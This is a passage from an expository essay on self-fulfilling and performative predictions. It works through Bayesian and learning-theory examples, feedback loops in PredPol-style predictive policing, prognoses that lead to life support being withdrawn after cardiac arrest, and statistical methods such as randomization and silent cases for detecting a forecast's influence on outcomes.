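Keeping old data slows correction under partial influence, but here it stabilizes the predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a theorem that retraining on the latest data converges when the model's influence is weak enough. For a single published probability, this means the slope of the response function must stay between −1 and 1. A predictor that averages over its whole record requires only a slope below 1 at the fixed point, so it converges even when the audience strongly overreacts in the opposite direction.

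The predictor still learns very little in the extreme example. The event happens in every other round, and the predictor treats it as a coin toss, although the published number completely determines the outcome. A theory that took this number into account would predict every round correctly.

### Which of these is a drift

Farina and Perdomo prove a result that holds however people respond to the predictions, so it covers all four responses. It applies to "no-regret" learners, whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If such a learner picks at random among all the models it has used so far, the mixture is performatively stable, which means that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces. A predictor that publishes the plain average of its record is a no-regret learner when loss is measured by squared error. After 10,000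 rounds, its expected average error exceeds that of the best fixed number by at most about 0.001.

They present this as a reason why ordinary learning methods do not cause runaway feedback, and they are right that a predictor of this kind has no tendency to push its forecasts to ever greater extremes. But the guarantee has the same limit as the betting market's, since it compares fixed numbers only on data that the predictor's own answers influenced. Both 0.1 and 0.9 pass this test in the example with several fixed points, and every number passes it in the Pólya urn.

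The phrase "drift toward self-fulfilling explanations" should mean more than stability. It suggests that m tends to move away from the rate that silent cases would show, towards a value that is accurate only because the predictor publishes it. Under Chan's partial influence, m instead moves towards the silent rate, though perhaps too slowly to help anyone. In the Pólya urn, m has no expected movement, so "chance lock-in" is a better description. A self-defeating forecast can move m away from the silent rate, but that movement is not self-fulfilling.

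The phrase fits the response with several fixed points, but only above 0.8, where the movement is so slow that early luck and the prior matter far more. (How a designer might choose among such fixed points is a separate problem, which comes up within a single training run of Scientist AI.) The constant push produces a much clearer drift, even without an unlucky start. A predictor that starts with the correct silent rate of 20%, at N = 10, and faces the response r(m) = 0.06 + 0.9m is expected to publish about 28% by N = 100 and 40% by N = 10,000, on its way to 60%. Along the way, the event keeps happening slightly more often than predicted.

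## Crime forecasts that decide where police look

Predictive policing uses statistics to forecast where crime will occur, or who will be involved, so that police can act beforehand. When a forecast sends officers to a street, they may find offences there that nobody would otherwise have recorded, and those offences enter the data for the next forecast. The street can then look more dangerous even if the amount of crime on it hasn't changed. Police records alone can therefore confirm a forecast, just as the bank examiner's records alone could confirm the warning she had read.

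The best-known system was PredPol, which an American company of the same name sold to police departments. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, describes how it worked. The software divided a city into boxes 500 feet on each side and estimated a crime rate for every box before each shift:

rate = background rate of the box + sum of θω·exp(−ω × age) over its past incidents

Each recorded incident raises the estimate for its box, and the increase fades over time at a rate set by ω. In total, one incident adds θ to the number of further incidents the software expects. Officers received a map of the highest-ranked boxes and patrolled them between calls.

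The formula comes from research on earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an explanation of why it suits earthquakes better than crime. Seismographs register earthquakes wherever they happen, whereas many offences enter police records only if an officer sees them.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of performative prediction, gives a similar example from lending. A lender that follows a model's advice gets repayment data only from the applicants it approved. Patrols likewise affect crime data mainly by determining where it is collected, although they can also deter crime.

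### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts, East and West, have the same amount of crime, and a day's patrol in either one has a 10% chance of finding an incident. Police have so far recorded 60 incidents in East and 40 in West. Each day they send their one patrol to East with a probability equal to East's share of the recorded incidents.

Over the next 100 days, the patrol spends about 60 days in East and finds 6 incidents, and spends about 40 days in West and finds 4. The record now holds 66 incidents from East and 44 from West, so East's share is still 60%. The share changes only by chance, as in the Pólya urn, with no tendency to move towards the true figure of 50%.

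PredPol sent officers to the top-ranked boxes instead of choosing at random. If the patrol goes to East every day because East ranks first, it finds about 10 incidents in 100 days, and East's share rises to 64%. After 1,000 days, East's share is 80%. West adds nothing to the record, just as it would if it had no crime.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 simulation in which Chapman and colleagues scattered crimes at random, ran PredPol's algorithm on them and sent police to the ten top-ranked areas. Clear hot spots formed within 48 simulated days, but none formed when the team removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues suspect that the small number of patrols caused the hot spots, since ten areas would have received all the police even if the algorithm had ranked every area equally.

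### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) analysed the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Their model also has two districts and one officer, who goes to each district with a probability equal to its share of the recorded incidents. The officer finds an incident there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate. That rate is fixed, so patrols do not deter crime, and the record is only a count of the incidents found in each district.

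If only crimes the officer finds enter the record and the true crime rates differ even slightly, the district with the higher rate eventually receives all the patrols. With rates of 10% and 11%, dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give the 10% district 10/21 of them, or 47.6%, but in the long run the model gives it none. The difference in crime counts twice, because the 11% district attracts more patrols and each patrol there also finds more crime on average.

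This result holds in the limit, which the counts approach very slowly when the rates are so close. In this urn, the count for the 10% district grows roughly as the 10/11 power of the count for the other. To halve the ratio between them, the larger count has to grow by a factor of 2^11, or about 2,000. If the rates were 10% and 20%, a fourfold increase would be enough. The runaway loop therefore matters when crime rates differ a lot between districts, and it exaggerates that true difference. When the rates are similar, the imbalance inherited from earlier policing is the bigger problem.

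Real records also include incidents that residents report, and these arrive from both districts wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues give the two kinds of incident separate weights in the record. For the 10% and 11% districts, their equation gives these results:

| Weight of resident reports | Long-run share of patrols in the 10% district |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One tenth | 37.6% |
| One half | 46.4% |
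| All | 47.6% |

Even a small weight on reports stops the runaway, and at a weight of one half, the district falls about one percentage point short of its proportional share. Some distortion remains unless the record excludes what the officer finds.

The paper's correction discounts finds from heavily patrolled districts. It records each incident found in one district with a probability equal to the other district's current share. In the East and West example, each of the 6 finds in East counts with probability 0.4 and each of the 4 finds in West with probability 0.6, so each district adds 2.4 incidents on average. East keeps its inherited surplus of 20 incidents, but the surplus becomes a smaller part of a growing record. East's share falls from 60% to 55% after about 2,000 patrols and continues towards 50%. When the true rates differ, the districts' shares converge on their true shares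 of crime.

The correction changes only the forecast's input data, so a police department could use it without access to the vendor's algorithm. The department would, however, need to know which incidents its officers found and which ones residents reported.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, had earlier tested PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To compare these records with actual drug use, they needed an estimate that did not depend on policing. They made one by combining a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which asks people directly about their drug use.

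Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, whose residents were mostly non-white and poor, had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas. Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have sent police to each part of the city. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

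The algorithm produced these figures from historical records that its forecasts could not change, so they reflect an imbalance already in the records rather than a feedback loop. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which they raised the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. Compared with the run without extra crimes, the predicted crime rate in targeted places moved further and further from the rate elsewhere.

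The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how PredPol's algorithm responds to extra finds, but not how many extra finds real patrols produce.

### Do resident reports break the loop?

PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and its customers mostly gave it data on burglaries, car thefts and similar offences that victims report. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), who studied its use in Los Angeles, raised this objection to the Oakland study in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* They argued that any self-reinforcement in such data would send police to places where residents were already calling for help.

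Lum replied to similar objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of it, and their Oakland data included reported incidents as well as arrests. She added that people in some neighbourhoods report crime more readily than people in others, so reports are not a representative sample either.

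There is evidence that police activity influences how often people report crime. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites a study of 26 American cities in which 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household larceny. It also cites a study of Milwaukee, where minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. But these effects are small or unusual compared with how much enforcement can change the recorded number of offences that police discover themselves. After New York adopted a stricter policing strategy in the 1990s, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003.

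The objection is therefore stronger for burglary than for drugs or illegal weapons, where it is weak. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, likewise rates the feedback problem as worse for offences that officers discover, such as through stop and search. Its example of a system in use is a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police.

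### Evidence from the field

The Los Angeles trial ran from November 2011 to January 2013 in three police divisions. On randomly chosen days, officers received a map of 20 boxes selected by either the algorithm or a human analyst, without knowing which. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes. Brantingham and colleagues found that recorded crime was also higher in the algorithm's boxes, and that arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. The racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

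This is evidence against one kind of harm, but it hardly tests the feedback loop. The forecasts did not use the arrests as input, and both maps drew on police records, so an imbalance in those records could affect both. The researchers thought pessimism might be warranted if a department used arrests or discretionary offences as input.

Jabri's study comes closer because it has something like silent cases. In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used. The software kept computing the boxes it would have chosen under the old settings, but officers no longer received them. Jabri compared these withheld boxes with similar boxes that officers had received before the change. Sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, and there was weaker evidence that it increased recorded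 traffic incidents.

So the same patrols can make a burglary forecast partly self-defeating, because officers deter burglaries, and would make a forecast of traffic offences partly self-confirming, because officers record more of them. PredPol did not use traffic incidents as inputs in that jurisdiction, so Jabri observed patrols affecting traffic records but not those records affecting later forecasts.

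Recent work on the full loop still relies on simulation. *FairSense* (2025) includes a simulation in which incidents near predicted hot spots are more likely to be discovered. Semsar and colleagues used real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore, in eight versions. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, and in four versions residents also reported 40% of crimes. With PredPol, patrols became less evenly matched to crime across neighbourhoods in all eight versions. The same happened in six versions with ordinary hot-spot maps based on the past month, and in three with maps based on a longer history, so the problem is not limited to sophisticated algorithms.

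The direction of the shift also varied with the types of crime included. When the simulation used all types, PredPol in most versions shifted patrols towards white neighbourhoods, but with aggravated assaults alone it shifted them towards black ones. The imbalance sometimes shrank temporarily as the pattern of real crime changed, which makes it hard to tell how much of the movement came from feedback. The simulation also leaves out deterrence.

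Many police departments have since given up stand-alone forecasting. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*, an overview from July 2026, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) found persistent racial and income disparities between targeted and untargeted neighbourhoods in 5.9 million real PredPol predictions, though such disparities can arise without a feedback loop. A later analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that almost none matched a reported crime, which is hard to reconcile with strong self-confirmation there.

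By then PredPol had become Geolitica, and SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, later took over its clients. The European Union now bans systems that forecast crime by profiling individuals. Some police departments still use place-based forecasting, and 24 Канал's *Камеры, алгоритмы и полиция* reports that police in Sarasota, Florida, began a pilot in February 2026.

### Adding the patrols to the theory

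The East and West example shows what a Bayesian predictor would conclude from such records. In the version where each area's share of patrols follows its share of recorded incidents, the predictor receives 1,000 days of new data. Theory U (unequal) puts the chance of finding an incident at 12% per patrol in East and 8% in West. Theory Q (equal), the true theory, puts it at 10% in both.

| Result of one patrol | Probability under U | Probability under Q | Number of patrols |
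|---|---|---|---|
| East, incident found | 0.12 | 0.10 | 60 |
| East, nothing found | 0.88 | 0.90 | 540 |
| West, incident found | 0.08 | 0.10 | 40 |
| West, nothing found | 0.92 | 0.90 | 360 |

A crime database contains only the 100 incidents. A predictor that ignores patrols puts East's expected share of them at 60% under U and 50% under Q. Each incident in East therefore multiplies the odds of U over Q by 1.2, and each incident in West by 0.8. Together, the 100 incidents give odds of about 7.5 to 1 in favour of U. After 5,000 days with the same proportions, the odds would be about 24,000 to 1.

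If the predictor also has the patrol log, it can use all four rows. The 540 days on which officers found nothing in East count against U, and the likelihood ratio becomes about 9 to 1 in favour of Q. After 5,000 days it would be about 63,000 to 1. Both calculations use the same incidents. The false theory gained weight because the predictor treated a list of where police had found crime as a list of where crime had happened.

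The crime predictor needs an account of how incidents get into the record, along with data on patrols that found nothing, which a crime database leaves out. It doesn't need a theory of how people respond to forecasts, unlike the predictor in the bank example, which was missing a theory of how depositors react to a warning.

Some errors would remain. The calculation assumes that patrols are equally good at finding crime in both districts, but Semsar and colleagues point out that officers may be more vigilant in an area that the software has flagged. They would then find more crime per patrol in East, and the log would again favour U. If every patrol goes to East, the log contains no information about West. Without reports from residents, the predictor's beliefs about crime in West would stay at its prior until a patrol went there.

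## Medical prognoses that lead to treatment being withdrawn

A medical prognosis can change the event it predicts, whereas patrols mostly change which crimes are recorded. The best-studied example is prognosis after cardiac arrest. When the heart stops, the brain loses its oxygen supply, and many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart the heart. Doctors then run tests to predict whether the brain will recover. If the results are bad enough, they and the family may agree to withdraw life support, and the patient almost always dies. Researchers who later compare test results with outcomes usually count the prediction as correct.

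Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe Hans, a 62-year-old patient whose treatment is withdrawn because of a poor prognosis. They accept that the decision can be highly reasonable, but argue that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake. Doctors' judgement suffers too. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, argue that each death after withdrawal reinforces the belief that the prognosis was poor.

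### What a death after withdrawal can show

Suppose 50 comatose patients have the same bad test result. Theory H (hopeless) gives such patients a 1% chance of recovery, and theory C (chance) gives them 20%. Doctors withdraw life support from all 50, and all 50 die. If neither theory accounts for the withdrawal of life support, each death multiplies the odds of H over C by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, and all 50 deaths together multiply them by about 42,000.

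Now suppose that both theories give those chances only for patients who stay on life support, and that both predict death after withdrawal. Each death after withdrawal is then equally likely under H and C, so no number of these deaths changes the odds. A hospital that always acts on the test will find the test equally accurate whether the prognosis is true or self-confirming. Patients with the same result who stayed on life support would serve as silent cases. If two out of ten such patients recovered, the odds would shift towards C by a factor of about 73.

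### How often death follows withdrawal

Elmer and colleagues studied 2,391 comatose patients treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 left hospital still unresponsive or met the criteria for brain death. The researchers classed the outcomes of the other 1,431 as uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, in some cases perhaps after doctors had limited their treatment.

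The share of patients who could have recovered is 26% if all 1,431 would have died or stayed unresponsive anyway, and 86% if all of them would have recovered. The true share is surely much closer to 26%, but we can't tell how close from the outcomes alone.

To narrow the range, the researchers asked 38 specialists to review the uncertain cases, with three or four usually looking at each one. At least one specialist put the patient's chance of recovery at 1% or more in 64% of cases, and all of them did in 16%. In 86% of cases, every specialist put the chance below 10%. The specialists also rated 30 patients who had recovered, without knowing the outcome, and gave all of them a chance above 25%. But they knew that the patients in the uncertain cases had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawing treatment hides mistaken prognoses.

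Withdrawal is also common elsewhere. Lagebrant's *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* found that in an international trial with 1,829 patients, doctors withdrew life support from 36%, for neurological or other reasons. Among patients without the trial's formal prognostic assessment, half of the withdrawals came within 53 hours.

### Patients who stayed on life support

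In some places doctors rarely withdraw life support, so their patients provide something close to silent cases. South Korea has permitted withdrawal since 2018, but doctors at one Seoul hospital do it only for organ donation, according to *Hyperacute Cytokine Kinetics and Early Interleukin-10 Elevation as Predictors of Neurological Outcome*. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (Youn, Park and colleagues, 2022) used a Korean registry in which only 12 of 1,373 patients had life support withdrawn. It analysed 660 who were still unconscious on the fourth day without sedation. Six months later, 108 of them (16%) could live independently.

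Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still in a coma three days after their cardiac arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well.

The table gives each test's false-positive rate, the share of patients with a good recovery for whom the test had predicted a bad one.

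| Bad sign | Korea, first week | Germany, within 7 days | Germany, within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 0 of 71 | 5 of 29 (17.2%) | 1 of 33 (3.0%) |
| Severely abnormal brain waves (EEG) | 0 of 43 | 2 of 19 (10.5%) | 0 of 20 |
| No response in the cortex to nerve stimulation | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
| High blood level of a protein that injured neurons release | 3 of 56 (5.4%) | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |
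| Widespread damage on a CT scan | 9 of 99 (9.1%) | not studied | not studied |
| Widespread damage on an MRI scan | 0 of 50 | not studied | not studied |

Some single signs are wrong often enough to matter, especially in the first week. Pairs of signs were much more reliable. No Korean patient with any two of the signs in the table recovered well. In Germany, one patient with two bad signs in the first week recovered well, and that patient had no bad signs by the second week. A hospital that withdrew life support after two bad signs in the first week would probably have recorded this patient's death as a correct prediction.

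The German study excluded 39 patients because their treatment had ended early. Any of them who could have recovered would probably have been false positives, so the actual false-positive rates may be higher than those in the table. Goetze and colleagues reply that the excluded patients' test results resembled those of patients who did badly, not those of patients who recovered. This suggests that treatment wasn't withdrawn carelessly, but it can't rule out false positives, since a false positive is a patient who could recover despite bad test results.

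Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of hospital directly in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*. They took 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after the arrest. They matched as many as possible with patients from the Korean registry and from an Italian study in which withdrawal was rare or absent. They matched on age, the length of the arrest, the number of bad signs and other details.

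Among matched patients with two or more bad signs, nobody in either group recovered well. All those whose doctors withdrew life support died, whereas 15% of their Korean matches and 25% of their Italian matches survived with severe disability.

The results were very different once the comparison included patients with fewer signs. Of 298 patients whose doctors withdrew life support, one recovered well, compared with 55 of their 298 Korean matches. In the Italian comparison, the figures were none and 43 out of 166. No Korean match with two or more signs recovered well, so all 55 recoveries were among the 148 with fewer than two, a rate of 37%. The same calculation for the Italian matches gives 46%.

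Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 17% to 18% of the 497 patients, or more than 80 people, would have recovered well if treatment had continued. That estimate may be too high, because doctors see things that researchers don't record, and the patients whose treatment they withdrew may have been sicker than their matches. But the difference is large, and it appears with both the Korean and the Italian patients.

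### A harmful model that stays accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, examined the problem mathematically. In their setting, a hospital has so far treated either everyone or no one. It then introduces a model that predicts an outcome from one yes/no feature of the patient, and it treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold.

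They measure the model's accuracy by its AUC, a standard score for how well a model separates patients who have an outcome from those who don't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When the model sorts patients into only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors it put in the better group and the share of patients who died that it put in the worse group. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after the hospital starts to use it.

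Their example is radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a hospital that wants to spare people side effects decides to treat only those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% for fast-growing tumours but doesn't change it for slow-growing ones.

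| Policy | Slow-growing: survive / die | Fast-growing: survive / die | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone (before the model) | 70 / 30 | 50 / 50 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours (after) | 70 / 30 | 30 / 70 | 0.70 |

Before the change, 70 of the 120 survivors were in the better group and 50 of the 80 deaths were in the worse one, so the AUC was the average of 58% and 63%, or about 60%. Afterwards both shares were 70%, so the AUC rose to 70%, even though using the model had led to 20 more deaths.

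van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this happens under ordinary conditions. If a hospital gives a treatment to patients with the best predicted survival, and the treatment lowers survival in neither group, the AUC cannot fall. The model does harm if everyone used to get the treatment and it was helping the group that loses it. Life support after cardiac arrest fits this description whenever a patient with a bad prognosis could still have recovered.

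A model's AUC can fall even as patients do better. If the hospital had at first given no one radiotherapy and then given it to patients with fast-growing tumours, it would have saved 20 lives while the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.60. Anyone who monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model.

At first, the change shows up in the model's calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. The model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show more generally that a model in this setting that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed any treatment that mattered, so it was no use for deciding whom to treat. But if the hospital refits the model to its new records, the model will predict 30% and be well calibrated again, like the bank forecast at its fixed point.

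The theorems cover only a model with one feature, deployed once, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, so they don't show how common the problem is. In simulations where treatment helped on average, the AUC of some harmful models still rose by more than 0.1.

Validation should measure what happens to patients as well as how well the model predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They also favour models that predict the outcome separately with and without treatment. They found that guidance from American and European drug regulators still dealt mostly with monitoring predictive performance.

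### Combined tests and blinded studies

Many doctors would reply that most of these prognoses are right, and the evidence supports them for patients with several bad signs. None of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with two or more signs in Lagebrant and colleagues' data recovered well, so a true rate of good recovery above about 0.7% is unlikely. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a smaller check at a hospital that does withdraw life support, where doctors followed patients who had stayed on treatment despite poor findings and saw no unexpected late recoveries.

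Combining tests helps because two errors in the same patient are rarer than one. If two tests each wrongly predicted a bad outcome for 10% of patients who could recover, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong for only 1%. But the errors may not be independent, since leftover sedatives can affect several tests at once. Combining tests also doesn't remove the bias caused by withdrawing treatment. If doctors always withdrew life support after two bad results, those patients would die and the pair of tests would have a perfect record, even if it was often wrong. The evidence that the pair is reliable comes from patients who stayed on life support despite two bad results.

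Some researchers instead hide a test's result from the doctors who decide on treatment, so that it can't cause a withdrawal. This is an improvement, but the doctors still see other tests. If a patient has a hidden bad EEG and absent reflexes, the doctors may withdraw life support because of the reflexes, and the death will also count as evidence that the EEG is accurate.

The American Heart Association's 2025 guideline on care after cardiac arrest, *Part 11*, warns that self-fulfilling prophecies bias many of the published studies. It tells doctors not to rely on any single finding, and to wait at least 72 hours after the patient is back to normal temperature and off sedation before combining the findings. According to *A Critical Review on Misleading Evidence in Cardiac Arrest Trials*, the 2025 European guidelines call a poor outcome likely only if a patient still in a coma after 72 hours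 has at least two of six bad signs. A 2023 German guideline requires three before it calls treatment futile.

These rules leave many patients without a clear prognosis. In the Korean registry, the European criteria identified only about 60% of those who later did badly. Doctors sometimes withdraw life support from patients whose prognosis is unclear. In Lagebrant and colleagues' study, 194 of the 497 patients had no record of two bad signs, although the trials used somewhat different criteria. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that doctors had limited treatment early for about a third of patients with an indeterminate prognosis. When tests are inconclusive or disagree, the American guideline lists continued observation and repeated testing as an option. Waiting gives those patients time to recover and lets doctors see outcomes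 that could prove a prognosis wrong.

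## A predictor whose theories include the effect of its own answers

The bank, A/B and urn predictors had no theory in which an answer could affect an outcome. The obvious fix is to add such theories and update on the data as usual. If warnings cause bank failures, a theory that includes this effect should predict the record better than one that leaves it out, so updating should favour it. This works when the data can distinguish the two theories, which depends largely on which answers the predictor publishes.

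### Warned banks and silent ones

Under theory F, a bank fails with probability 60% whether or not the predictor warns about it. Under theory M, the bank fails with probability 60% after a warning and 5% without one. In this example, M is true.

| Fate of one bank | Probability under F | Probability under M | Factor applied to the odds of M over F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, fails | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
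| Warning, survives | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Silence, fails | 0.60 | 0.05 | about 0.083 |
| Silence, survives | 0.40 | 0.95 | 2.375 |

If the predictor warns about every bank, only the first two rows apply. M and F assign the same probabilities to the outcomes in those rows, so the odds between them never change, however many warnings the predictor gives. The ten warned banks raise the odds of each theory relative to S, the theory that all banks are sound, by the same factor of 94,000.

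M probably starts with less weight than F, because its description has to include the warnings. If that takes ten extra bits, F starts with 1,024 times the weight of M, and the ratio stays the same. Once the data have eliminated S, the predictor gives a bank that nobody has warned about a 59.9% chance of failure, although M gives the correct figure of 5%.

Now suppose the predictor issues no warning about ten banks and none of them fails. This evidence favours M by a factor of (0.95/0.40)^10, or about 5,700, which outweighs the penalty. The odds are now about 5.6 to 1 in favour of M, and the forecast for a bank without a warning drops from 59.9% to about 13%.

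Ten survivals in a row have a probability of 60% if M is true. If one of the ten banks had failed, the evidence would have favoured M by a factor of only about 200, and F would still lead by 5 to 1. On average, a silent case is worth almost exactly one bit in M's favour, so a ten-bit penalty takes about ten silent cases to overcome and a hundred-bit penalty about a hundred. The number of earlier warnings makes no difference, because the outcomes at warned banks favoured neither theory.

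### Varied answers

The predictor in the A/B model always announces something, sometimes "A" and sometimes "B". Suppose it makes five announcements of each kind and the outcome matches every time. A theory in which the outcome follows the answer, at the model's true rates of 99% for "A" and 100% for "B", gives this record a probability of 0.99^5, or about 0.95. A theory in which the outcome is a fair coin flip gives it a probability of 1/1,024. Ten rounds therefore favour the theory with influence by about 974 to 1.

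Ten announcements of "A", each followed by A, would have been far less useful, because a theory in which A happens 99% of the time whatever the predictor announces would fit them exactly as well.

Varied answers can also distinguish the theories in the Pólya urn, where the predictor always published its own average. If it published 30% or 70% by coin toss, a theory that the event's chance equals the published number would gain about 0.12 bits per case on a theory that the chance is always 50%. It would make up a ten-bit penalty in about 84 cases.

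But the predictor would then be publishing numbers that differ from its own estimates, whereas it can stay silent without making a false statement. Comparing outcomes with and without a forecast can also show whether publishing one raises the risk by a fixed amount regardless of the number, which varied answers alone cannot show.

### When the answer depends on the case

So far, the banks that received no warning have been otherwise like those that did. A real predictor would more likely warn about banks with weak accounts and not about those with strong ones. Under one possible theory, banks with weak accounts have a 60% chance of failing and banks with strong accounts have a 5% chance, whatever the predictor publishes. If the predictor warns about exactly the banks with weak accounts, this theory gives every outcome the same probability as M does. The banks that received no warning then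 can't help distinguish the theory from M, because they differ from the warned banks in their accounts as well as in whether they were warned about.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a case has features x, such as a bank's accounts. The predictor computes a prediction ŷ from x, and the outcome y depends on both. They want to know

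E[y | x, do(ŷ)]

which is the average outcome for cases with features x if someone sets the published prediction to ŷ from outside. If ŷ is a fixed function of x, the data contain only one prediction for each x, and a theory can attribute any effect of the prediction to the features instead. More data of the same kind don't help. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare the problem to a regression with two perfectly correlated inputs.

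They identify several ways to learn how a prediction affects the outcome. The simplest is to randomize predictions, so that cases with the same features receive different ones. This reveals the effect of any prediction within the range that the randomness covers. The random noise that some systems already add to their outputs to protect privacy would be enough. Randomness in a later decision would also work if the prediction affects the outcome only through that decision.

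Influence can also show up when the prediction is a more complicated function of the features than their direct effect on the outcome. Suppose x measures a bank's debt on a scale from 0 to 1, and its chance of failure is 0.2x + 0.5q, where q is the published probability. If the predictor publishes q = 0.6x, the chance of failure is 0.5x, which a theory that leaves out the forecast's influence can match with a steeper straight line. If it publishes q = 0.6x², the chance is 0.2x + 0.3x², which no straight line in x can match. A predictor that knew that debt's direct effect was linear could conclude that its own forecasts caused the curve.

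Yes/no predictions also help because two banks on either side of the cutoff for a warning may have nearly identical accounts, yet only one receives the warning. If failure rates jump at the cutoff, the warning probably caused the jump. The Wisconsin data on students near the cutoff for extra help support the same kind of inference. This inference assumes that the features themselves have no sudden effect at the cutoff. Applying the result to banks far from the cutoff also assumes that a warning adds the same amount of risk everywhere.

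Randomness is by far the best of these methods for a Bayesian with a wide set of theories. The others work by ruling out some theories in advance, such as one in which debt has a curved effect or one in which failures jump at the cutoff for some unrelated reason. A predictor that considers nearly every theory will include these too. They fit the data as well as the theory in which the predictor's answers influence outcomes, so the data don't change the prior odds between them.

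Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their results on census income data, to which they added simulated effects of prediction. They trained a model that took the earlier prediction as one of its inputs, then evaluated it on data produced by a different predictor. When the original predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, the model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. It then did worse on the new data than a model that ignored predictions. The problem went away when they rounded the original predictions, made them more complex, or added even a small amount of noise to them.

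Allowing for influence can backfire if the predictor's answers never vary independently of the cases, because the predictor may then overestimate its influence as easily as overlook it. All these methods also require a record of what the predictor published. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that benchmark datasets rarely contain one.

### The size of a test

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a direct test for influence. Before anyone trains or deploys a model, researchers assign yes/no predictions to cases at random and compare what happens to the two groups. With a standard chi-squared test at the 5% level, they estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

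N = 3.84 × (2s − s²)/(2d²)

where s is the sum of the two groups' event rates and d is the difference between them. The same formula applies to a comparison between warnings and silence.

| Failure rate in silence | Failure rate after a warning | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 6 |
| 5% | 9% | 313 |
| 5% | 6% | about 4,000 |

These are minimum figures. With that many cases, the expected result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the influence about half the time. Doubling the number of cases would raise the chance of detecting it to roughly 80%.

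Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. Such effects can be harmful. The difference in the second row of the table is four percentage points, the same size as the constant push that eventually moved a published forecast from 20% to 60% under strong partial influence.

Their test also assumes that the influence is the same for every kind of case. If warnings close some banks and lead regulators to rescue others, the two effects could cancel out and the test would detect no influence. Random answers can also be unethical. A false warning could close a sound bank, and a random prognosis could lead a doctor to withdraw life support. Withholding some answers at random is usually safer, though it also does harm when a withheld warning would have been right and useful.

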